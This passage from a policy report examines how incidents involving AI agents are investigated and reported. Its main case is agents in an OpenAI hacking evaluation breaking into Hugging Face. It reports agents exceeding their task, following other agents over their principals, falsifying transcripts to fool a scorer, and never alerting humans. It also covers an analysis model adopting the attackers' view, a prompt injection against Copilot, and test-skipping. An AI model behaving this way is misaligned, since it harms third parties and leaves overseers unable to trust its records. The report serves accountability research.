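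The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. The platform hosts data from AI systems that have taken similar tests, and the agents were looking there for clues about how the scorer worked. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. Early the next morning the same agent found a way to read files on one of the platform's servers, and others abandoned their projects to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours soon took part, and about 700 agents did so in total. By early on 12 July they had reached private repositories and database records. Then a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the researchers could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

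OpenAI first said, according to The Decoder, that the agents had broken in to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents seemed to want information about the scorer more than they wanted solutions. They had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When limited to one main motive per agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. The researchers had no time to check these classifications closely, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Which motive was more common still matters for prevention, because guarding the answers better can stop agents from stealing them but would do little about agents that already have an answer and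 want to disguise how they got it.

The agents understood what they were allowed to do. Many wrote that attacking another company fell outside their task, and a few raised ethical objections. One refused to take part. The agent that had found the way into Hugging Face also vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that this would be social engineering, or tricking a person into giving access. These objections rarely made much difference. "However task impossible, peers doing it," another agent reasoned. "We should continue." Across all the transcripts, the researchers found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did.

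Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, so that the record showed one command while the agent ran another. All the cases the researchers found were small and obvious tests of the technique. The agents said they tampered with the record to fool the scorer, and the researchers found only rare and weak signs of attempts to deceive people. In the clearest of these, agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious code they submitted to Hugging Face.

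On OpenAI's own question, the test did contribute. It gave many agents a task they could not complete honestly, and its subject matter led them towards the software store where they found one another. This explains why they looked for a way to cheat, but not why nearly all of the agents on the board carried on once cheating meant breaking into another company. An OpenAI researcher suggested that they may have treated requests on the board as instructions because the company had trained them to collaborate with other agents in some circumstances. The agreement did not allow the investigators to test that idea against the training records.

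### Using a participant to investigate

The three researchers had six days to examine more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes). They could not read all of this themselves, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. Copies of Sol searched the transcripts, sorted the messages and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The researchers then picked passages from the analysis to check by hand.

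One of the three semi-seriously called the result a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The researchers caught some mistakes but may have missed similar ones. One copy of Sol left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

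A subtler problem was that Sol tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The researchers asked a second copy to review the episode. It replied that the first might have overstated the concern, since the agent had obtained approval from the message board, where the approval came from other agents taking part in the attack. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

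The researchers saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Mother Jones reported that Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, though he thought that would probably change with future models. A model from another developer would at least not have been involved in the events, but using one might have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor, which OpenAI would have had to approve.

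These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The figure of 1,200 agents comes from a text search that anyone with the data could repeat. The researchers also tested their reconstructed timings against about 139,000 known ones, and the typical error was 12 seconds. The figure of 700 attackers depends on Sol's judgement of what each agent was doing, and the account of motives depends on it even more. The reassuring finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people is the most vulnerable, because deception is what a credulous reader would be most likely to miss.

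The records may also be incomplete. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained enough control of its systems to delete or change messages fairly easily. The researchers thought it unlikely that the agents had done so on any scale, but they could not check because OpenAI's dates excluded that week's transcripts. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record what agents do as security-critical infrastructure.

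### Drafts, redactions and publication

The researchers sent OpenAI a first draft of the report on 1 August and further versions on 2, 7, 13, 19 and 21 August. OpenAI replied with comments or redactions on 2, 12, 20 and 24 August, and the report appeared on 26 August.

The private version contained more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, so the authors paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. The company also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, along with some technical figures. Other suggestions went beyond confidentiality, and in response the authors made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They say they stand by their substantive claims but acknowledge that the risk of deterring developers from future investigations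 affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

To deal with disputed redactions, the agreement required a statement at the top of the report telling readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. The published statement reports no such removal. If there had been one, readers would have learned that something was missing, but not what it was. The requirement gives a developer some reason to be reasonable about redactions, but the company still makes the final decision.

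OpenAI published its own 38-page report on the same day. It covered the entire two months of misbehaviour, but in less depth than the researchers' 91-page report, which covered a shorter period. Neither report is a check on the other. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the agreement did not include confirming its claims.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found the outside report far more revealing than OpenAI's account, which thezvi wrote had mostly confirmed what people already knew, with little reflection on the company's decisions or its safety culture. The outside report could not supply that reflection, since its questions did not cover the company's decisions. It revealed more about the agents themselves, whose transcripts the researchers had and were permitted to write about.

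### Was it independent?

The investigators call the exercise an "excellent precedent" for third-party investigation. They point out that OpenAI let them investigate while its own inquiry was under way, answered their questions openly and provided more data when they asked.

Critics replied that the report should not be called independent at all. OpenAI had chosen the dates, approved the questions and kept the power to cut the text, and The Indian Express reported that the company had "dictated the terms". The researchers' free computing and any future access also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. Several critics praised the researchers but accused OpenAI of taking credit for outside scrutiny without submitting to much of it.

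The terms support the critics on the choice of subject. An investigator who cannot ask how training produced a behaviour, or whether the safeguards should have stopped it, is not fully investigating the developer. The FAA could not stop the NTSB from examining events before the week of the Washington crash, and the board traced the danger back to 2013. A similar inquiry at OpenAI would have gone back at least to May, when agents first used unauthorised message boards in training.

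The critics are less convincing on editorial control. OpenAI could redact the report, but the published version still describes hundreds of the company's agents attacking another firm and falsifying their own records, and it corrects the motive that OpenAI first gave. The arrangement also didn't keep the authors quiet elsewhere. According to Mother Jones, Cotra wrote on her Substack that, compared with the incidents of six months before, this one felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

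The inquiry appears to have become more independent as it went on. At first the researchers had only what OpenAI had selected. By the third visit they had a simple search rule for choosing transcripts and their own test of what it left out. They still relied on the company's word for some things, such as that nobody had edited the transcripts, but they no longer had to trust its choice of which transcripts mattered.

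Some critics thought the researchers should have refused to continue once they saw that important events fell outside the agreed dates. OpenAI had already announced METR's involvement, so a public withdrawal would have embarrassed the company and might have won better terms. Withdrawing might also have left the public with only OpenAI's report. The researchers instead accepted the limits and published them, so readers knew what had not been examined, but OpenAI had no strong reason to allow access to it.

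The inquiry sets a good precedent for access to raw transcripts and for involving outsiders early. It would set a bad one if other developers concluded from it that the company under investigation should decide which period and which questions the investigation covers.

Later work filled part of the gap. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and had found new vulnerabilities. This work tested the current safeguards but did not examine why the earlier ones had failed in July. By early November METR had published no follow-up on how training had produced the agents' behaviour.

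## How a case is opened: reporting duties, thresholds and jurisdiction

METR entered OpenAI's offices by invitation, and OpenAI might never have invited it if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack and announced the breach on 16 July 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed at the time that their models had escaped containment, and that the lack of disclosures from other developers did not prove their models had stayed contained. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar escape soon afterwards.

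Reporting laws are meant to make the discovery of incidents less dependent on an alert victim or a candid company. California has had one for frontier developers since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and the EU has rules for general-purpose models. The Hugging Face attack is a fair test of all three sets of rules.

### California

California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million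 per violation and applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers with less revenue have the same duty to report but face no penalty under that provision.

Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
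- A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm. The Act defines this as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evaded the control of its developer or user.
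- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

No one has reported any injuries from the attack on Hugging Face. It was a cyberattack without meaningful supervision, a type of conduct listed under catastrophic risk, but there is no sign that it caused close to $1 billion in damage. On its natural reading, the definition of catastrophic risk would not cover a model doing $900 million of damage to other companies if nobody was injured.

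The answer is less obvious for the remaining category, deception. The statute excludes an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. That is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill, and the agents that falsified their own records did something the test did not require.

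Even so, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The best support for his conclusion is probably the Act's requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk, which the Act does not explain further. OpenAI could also argue that the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and that such a program is neither a control nor a form of monitoring.

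Snow gave the state's view at the hearing before the evidence of falsified records was public. The outside researchers discovered the falsification on their third visit, on 15 and 16 August, and published the finding on 26 August. A developer faces the same difficulty with its 15-day deadline, because it may have to investigate an incident quite thoroughly before it can tell whether the law requires a report.

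A developer reports an incident on a form that covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The office must review the report, but the Act gives it no power to demand transcripts or question staff, and no duty to find out why the incident happened. Members of the public can also file reports, but the office does not have to review them. Hugging Face could have reported the attack this way.

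Legislators chose this narrow scope. A bill analysis from the California Legislature lists amendments that limited some incident categories to those that "actually result in harm". Another, from the California State Assembly, says the bill was narrowed to address opponents' concerns, including by dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Mission Local he believed the attack would have been covered by SB 1047, his earlier and stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener was running for Congress at the time and had an interest in being proved right, but the amendments show that the state gave up some of its ability to learn about near misses.

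### New York

The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same four categories as California's and almost identical wording, so a second Hugging Face attack in 2027 would probably fall below New York's threshold too.

New York's deadline is much tighter. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough facts to form a reasonable belief that one has. Because of the second condition, the 72 hours can begin while staff are still debating what to call the incident, when a company in California might claim that it had not yet "discovered" one.

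Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office must review them, but the reporting section does not require it to investigate. It can also write further rules, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, notes that these may include requirements for "post-critical safety incident information". The office could use that power to make developers explain what caused an incident as well as what happened, although the explanation would still come from the developer.

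New York first passed a broader definition, which the State Senate has since repealed. It covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", whether or not the harm followed. According to the National Law Review, these included the escape of model weights and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Hundreds of agents leaving their test environment and breaking into another company would probably have qualified. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March 2026, less than four months before the attack.

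The New York law is also limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. An unreleased model trained and tested entirely elsewhere would seem to fall outside the law, even if it attacked a New York business, unless the attack counted as operating in the state. Most of the activity in the Hugging Face case came from an unreleased model.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. The EU has delayed its obligations on high-risk systems, such as those used in education or the courts, until December 2027 and August 2028. In any case, *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that an agent is not necessarily a high-risk system. The duty that matters for frontier developers is in Article 55, under which providers of general-purpose models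 with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities.

The Act defines a serious incident as an event that led, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which providers can voluntarily follow to show they are meeting their obligations, sets reporting deadlines of two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the remaining kinds of harm.

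The cybersecurity deadline most likely explains why the EU was told about an attack that California did not require OpenAI to report. A cyberattack can qualify under the code without injuring anyone, and the code sets no minimum financial loss or number of deaths. GovAI states that OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but OpenAI may not have been required to, since companies sometimes notify regulators out of caution. The Act applies mainly to providers that place models on the EU market. It is debatable whether an unreleased research model counts, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the attack, was publicly available.

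The AI Office may investigate after receiving a report but does not have to. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand documents from a provider, evaluate the model and appoint independent experts to help. It has been able to enforce these powers with fines since August 2026. The state laws give no American authority comparable access to models. However, the Commission would use this access as a regulator, to check compliance or assess systemic risks, and the company would know that the Commission could fine it. GovAI adds that the EU rules do not require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

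Jurisdiction is also divided within the EU. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, while national market surveillance authorities supervise many of the systems that other companies build with them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that AI agents complicate this division and could delay intervention. If an agent built by a German company on an American model leaks private data, the fault may lie in the model, the company's code, or both, and each authority may at first see only part of the evidence.

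| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
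| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What the recipient must do | Review it | Review it | No duty to investigate, but power to demand documents and evaluate models |
| The Hugging Face attack | Below the threshold, officials said | Probably below the threshold | OpenAI notified the authorities |

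### What a harm threshold leaves out

A threshold based on harm excludes most near misses, even though an investigator would ask almost the same questions about an agent that escaped containment and did little damage as about one that hurt somebody.

The problem is worse during testing and training, when developers run their newest models, sometimes with safeguards deliberately switched off. Both state laws cover risks from developing a model as well as releasing it, and both reporting forms ask about internal use. If a model under test in California killed someone, the developer would have to report it. But most internal events do not have to be reported, because they rarely injure anyone and the one category that does not require harm has an exception for some evaluations.

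GovAI observes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government evaluators. These sources are useful, but each depends on somebody outside the reporting system noticing an event or choosing to talk about it. SB 53 adds another route by protecting employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they tell the state Attorney General, or a federal authority, about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Such an employee could therefore raise an alarm about an event that her employer did not have to report, as long as she had reasonable cause to think the danger was that serious.

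The reporting laws give voluntary investigators little help. California exempts incident reports from its public records law but lets the state share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies. New York's office can share them with other government bodies. Neither law provides for sending a report to a non-profit such as METR, so the researchers best prepared to study an incident might never learn that a developer had reported it. The public will get anonymised totals in annual reports, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. These may show a trend, but they will not identify the companies that an outside researcher would need to approach.

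### The case for a narrow duty

If a wider duty required every developer to report every case like the 44 that METR documented, an agency could soon have more reports than it could read. The FAA had hundreds of flagged encounters at Reagan National Airport and still missed the pattern, and a government office with a few AI specialists could easily miss one too.

A near miss is also hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the problem to a 2022 American law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it. The paper adds that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. If the law required reports of any model behaviour that "could have" caused harm, reporting would depend on how cautious a company's lawyers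 were, and could range from every strange transcript to almost nothing. The Office of Emergency Services had a similar problem in mind when it told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

When the duty to report starts at discovery, a company that monitors its agents closely will find and report more incidents than one that barely looks, so it may appear more dangerous. If each report brings bad publicity or a visit from a regulator, the duty could discourage the monitoring that investigators depend on.

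These objections are better arguments for sorting reports than for refusing to receive them. An office can ask for two paragraphs about a near miss and a full account of a serious intrusion, and it can publish its criteria for taking a closer look. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) lists the sorting of incident information among the choices California still has to make, and argues that the state will need to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. A narrow threshold reduces the office's workload, but in July it did so by excluding the attack on Hugging Face. Even OpenAI no longer defends the existing scope. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it now wants the law to require monitoring of models under training or evaluation for conduct that could compromise another company's confidential information.

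### The inquiries already under way

Authorities do not need a mandatory report to open a case, and several opened one after reading about the attack on Hugging Face in the news. Their response was slow at first. Branch (2026), of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, complained on 30 July in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight* that the incident had not yet prompted significant oversight from Congress. Branch wanted hearings on, among other things, the days between Hugging Face repelling the attack and OpenAI discovering its own part in it.

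By 9 September members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", Mission Local reported. A letter from individual members has no legal force. A committee can issue a subpoena, so Senator Hawley's planned subcommittee investigation could be more useful than his 16 written questions. A committee can also ask about almost anything related to possible legislation, including matters that OpenAI kept out of METR's agreement. But its members set the agenda and have their own political reasons for choosing witnesses. A hearing is also poorly equipped to settle disagreements such as the one at the House hearing in December over whether the hacks ultimately resulted from human decisions.

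California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, also announced an investigation into the attack. He may be able to investigate under SB 53 even if the incident was not reportable. The Act requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover the risk of models circumventing oversight during internal use. The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework or makes materially misleading statements about it. He could therefore ask what OpenAI had promised, what its staff knew in early July and why they restarted the agents. However, if the company had followed a weak framework, it might not have violated that part of the Act, and the reasons for the agents' behaviour could remain unexplained.

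The FTC has a similar limitation. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on incidents and safeguards, but in a consumer-protection case it would have to connect those documents to unfair or deceptive conduct. The eight state attorneys general who sued OpenAI also have to prove consumer-protection claims. None of these authorities has to explain how training produced the behaviour or tell other developers how to avoid it.

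Still, between them they can ask some of the questions that OpenAI's agreement with the outside researchers left out, such as who approved the restart on 7 July. An attorney general can use legal powers to seek an answer, but the employee who gives it will know that her words could become evidence in a lawsuit against her company.

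## Getting and reading the evidence

In 2025, security researchers discovered that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read its users' inboxes, reveal confidential data. The email carried hidden instructions, and the user did not have to click on anything. Ezell and colleagues use this flaw, called EchoLeak, to show what an investigator can and cannot learn from public information. Copilot's filters had clearly missed the instructions. But nobody outside Microsoft could tell whether the model had misclassified them as a request from its user, or had classified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures need different fixes, so outsiders also could not judge whether Microsoft's patch was enough.

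### Which records point to which cause

To go further, an investigator would start with Copilot's activity log, which records all the inputs and outputs of the model and the code around it. Contextual causes, such as an ambiguous task or planted instructions, should appear in the user's request and in the outside material the agent read. Records from the agent's tools matter too. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-service agent that looks up each customer's past orders. When the ordering system limits the number of requests, the agent gets no history and falls back on generic advice, so somebody who read only its answers would probably blame the model.

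To identify system causes, an investigator needs material held by the developer. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began bringing up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and its developer, xAI, blamed a change to the chatbot's standing instructions. An investigator could check that explanation quickly with dated copies of those instructions. It would be harder to find out which of OpenAI's changes caused the GPT-4o update to flatter users. An investigator would need the training data, the scores the model received in training, and a working copy of the model.

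Cognitive errors are easiest to find in transcripts that include the agent's written reasoning. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, for example, the reasoning contained an explicit plan to cheat by skipping tests. But Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its actions, and that a model that developers penalise for reasoning about cheating may learn to hide its cheating. An investigator therefore needs the training records to decide how far to trust a transcript. Agents may also alter their own records, so it helps to have copies the agents could not access.

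None of this would explain why a manager let a test continue. The framework has no separate category for such decisions. But Ezell and colleagues cite an aviation scheme, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, that devotes two of its four levels to the organisation and its supervisors. Sidhu and colleagues do ask for this "organisational context", including who approved changes, what risks the company assumed, and how staff could raise concerns with their superiors. Much of this should be in documents, but investigators have to interview staff to learn whether anybody followed them.

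### Three levels of access

Few investigators get all of this. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) classifies investigations by what the investigator can reach. Full (white-box) access includes the model's weights, its training data and the records of how the developer made it. Partial (grey-box) access covers the logs, instructions, tool records and searchable documents of a system in use, but not the inside of the model. Outside (black-box) access covers only the system's inputs and outputs.

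The paper follows one invented incident through all three levels. A financial advice firm uses an agent built on another company's model. Over several weeks the agent starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product, and eventually it makes an unauthorised transaction. Somebody may have corrupted the examples used in the model's later training, planted a false entry in the documents the agent searches, or given it hidden instructions. The cause could also be a model update or a weak check on transactions.

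The firm, which has partial access, finds from its logs that the transaction checks ran as configured. It also finds that the suspicious entry in its documents does not reproduce the steering by itself. This supports a medium-confidence account of what happened inside its own systems. The model's provider, with full access, uses a technique that estimates which training examples influenced a behaviour. It links the steering to corrupted examples, a finding rated as high confidence. A regulator with outside access reaches a low-confidence conclusion. By experimenting on a substitute that imitates the real system, it can show that the harmful advice was systematic, but it cannot tell whether the fault lay in the model or in the material the model received. It also learns that the provider has since updated the model.

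The example is a little too neat, because Dehghantanha and Homayoun chose the cause themselves. They warn that methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate in large models and do not prove causation, and they have not yet tested their procedure on a set of real investigations. Their ratings of what each party can find out also don't account for what it would prefer to find. In the example, the provider traces the fault to its own training data. A real provider might prefer to blame the firm's documents, and the firm's test of the suspicious entry would then be the best evidence against that claim. An investigator with partial access can therefore be useful even when the developer has much better evidence.

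A regulator doesn't have to be the worst-informed party, either. The paper defines the levels by what an investigator can obtain, whatever its official role, and its regulator starts at the lowest level because it has to ask others for evidence. METR and Redwood had no legal powers at OpenAI, but they got partial access, including the agents' raw reasoning. A board that could subpoena the training records and the model might get full access.

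A board with compulsory powers can also demand evidence from companies other than the developer. According to a later OpenAI update reported by The Decoder, the July attack also compromised credentials on four platforms besides Hugging Face. Those platforms may have logs that would help check OpenAI's account of the attack, but OpenAI cannot consent on their behalf. A voluntary investigator would need each platform's agreement to get the logs, whereas a board could subpoena them.

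### Records that disappear first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime try to collect the most fragile evidence first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose an order for collecting evidence from AI systems, and the table gives a shortened version.

| Evidence, most fragile first | What it helps to establish | How investigators lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of the chips running the model | The model's internal state during the incident | The next request may overwrite it |
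| The full text presented to the model | Contextual causes, such as planted instructions | It usually goes with the request unless the system logs it |
| Activity logs | The order of events and all three kinds of cause | Nobody switched logging on, or the company deleted the logs on schedule |
| Documents the agent could search | Contextual causes, such as false information | People add, edit and remove entries |
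| Stored records of the agent's actions and tools | Cognitive errors and faulty tools | The software around the model may not keep them |
| The model's weights | Whether the behaviour recurs | They last, but only the developer may have them |
| Training data and training records | System causes | They last, but seldom leave the developer |

The evidence at the top of the table usually cannot be recovered after an incident. Once a chip has handled thousands of other requests, its earlier contents can no longer be subpoenaed, so the developer must have set up recording in advance. The evidence at the bottom lasts much longer, but the people who first notice the harm can rarely get access to it.

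Companies also delete logs on purpose. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements under which they would store nothing unless the law required it. If a customer discovers an incident after six weeks, the transcript may be gone.

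These policies exist partly to protect people's privacy. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information even from records a company has tried to anonymise. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or shopping through a user's accounts. Privacy is a weaker objection to keeping logs from internal tests, like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because no customer is using the system.

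A duty to keep records has to exist before an incident because companies destroy evidence for innocent reasons. On 6 July, OpenAI erased its agents' messages when it switched to a fresh copy of its software store after an outage. A rule that developers must copy data before clearing a system might have saved the messages. Anthropic could look for past incidents because it had kept its evaluation transcripts. On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its models' escape, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of those transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems.

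The EU AI Act contains a duty of this kind for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, in enough detail to reconstruct how they functioned, and Article 19 covers keeping those logs. But the EU has postponed its high-risk obligations, and they do not cover every powerful model. According to Ezell and colleagues, a 2025 draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models asked developers to report the chain of events behind an incident "as far as it is reconstructable". A developer that kept few logs could meet that standard with a report containing little detail.

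Dehghantanha and Homayoun also want "model version attestation", a verifiable, dated record that links a behaviour to the exact model, settings and documents that produced it. Without one, if a provider updates its model after an incident, an outside investigator may test the wrong version. The AI Act does not yet define such a record.

If the records are gone, an investigator who works by consent can look for copies elsewhere, such as in the victim's logs, and interview staff who saw the originals. The developer may let the investigator rerun the model in a similar situation, but models can behave differently each time, so one harmless run proves little. The investigator can also estimate how much is missing, as METR and Redwood did at OpenAI, and publish the estimate. A board cannot recover a deleted file either, but it can question under oath the person who deleted it, and a company that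 destroys evidence after receiving a subpoena risks prosecution.

### Staff, pay and computing

Investigators also need the skills to interpret the evidence that survives. Ezell and colleagues expect confidential incident data to go mainly to a few parties, such as regulators, who may lack the expertise to analyse it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that AI forensics has no supply of trained investigators comparable to that in disk forensics. Public boards and non-profits would both compete with AI developers for the few people who have the training.

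METR has found hiring hard even with money to spend. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the problem was a shortage of talent rather than funds. At the time, METR had about 35 employees, fewer than a tenth as many as the NTSB, and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which relays the interview, adds that METR has since secured commitments of about $71 million over six months. In an undated fundraising post under the name elizabethbarnes, she also called growing the team METR's "central constraint", but she attributed part of the difficulty to fundraising, because AI companies' pay was rising so fast.

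METR's pay is now close to what developers offer. After the OpenAI inquiry, it advertised for a cyberforensics specialist at $402,048 to $578,583, according to Ottenheimer's *METR DFIR Role* (2026), a hostile post on a security blog. OpenAI had offered $295,000 to $445,000 for a safety researcher, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*. But developers can also offer company shares, which non-profits don't have.

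A public board would find these salaries harder to match. The standard US federal pay scale stops a little below $200,000, although Congress can let an agency pay more. Government hiring is also often slow, especially for posts that need a security clearance. METR and Redwood, by contrast, started work at OpenAI on the day they agreed terms.

A security clearance would matter if an agent broke into a military network, or if the transcripts contained classified information about weapons. Government staff can get a clearance more easily than employees of a non-profit, who need a government sponsor. But most of what a developer wants to protect is commercially secret rather than classified, and a clearance doesn't give investigators a right to see it.

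The British government has built up technical skill. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models itself, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes one test in which the institute ran Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and deliberately gave it internet access. The model took a series of unauthorised actions online, which the institute reported on 4 August 2026. The episode reflects poorly on the institute's precautions, but it shows that civil servants were doing much the same kind of work as METR. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has also tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. After the Hugging Face attack, *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, urged the federal government to arrange more access to frontier models, secure computers to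 run them on, and training for its staff. The proposal was meant for defensive research, but an investigating board would need the same things.

Computing costs depend on what the investigator wants to do. A board with the NTSB's budget could pay for the $400,000 of model time that METR and Redwood accepted from OpenAI, so it would not need gifts from the company under investigation. Retraining a frontier model without part of its data would cost far more, and even a board with that budget might have to design the experiment and watch the developer run it.

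### Keeping the developer's secrets

A developer that gives an investigator access to its files also has to rely on the investigator's computer security. METR is an attractive target for attackers because, according to its *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single study. In August 2026, METR published an account of two security incidents from earlier that year (METR, 2026).

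In March a METR researcher ran some agents on a personal rented server, behind an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check. An intruder found the server, asked an agent for the key to METR's account with a model developer, and got it. Over three weeks the intruder used up credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its normal tests also use large amounts of computing, and because the developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill.

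In May, hackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, a bug in its public transcript viewer made unpublished evaluation data accessible. The database was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, but it accidentally included some sensitive data. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it. METR believes the hackers never discovered the bug and that nobody obtained sensitive information through either incident.

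METR keeps unreleased models and confidential company information behind internal barriers. These limited the damage in March, when a researcher's server was exposed, because the researcher had no access to sensitive material. In May, however, some data that should have been behind the barriers was not. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. A developer could reasonably hesitate before sending METR training data. It might also give METR credit for publishing its mistakes, although several AI companies saw the post beforehand and METR made minor wording changes in response to their feedback.

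A public board would hold the same kind of secrets and attract the same thieves. Either body could reduce the risk by working in the developer's offices, as Ezell and colleagues suggest for the most sensitive material. Confidential files would then stay on site, but the investigators would depend on the developer for continued access and working computers. An agency with a legal right of entry would be in a stronger position if the developer tried to withdraw that access.

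### Power and knowledge

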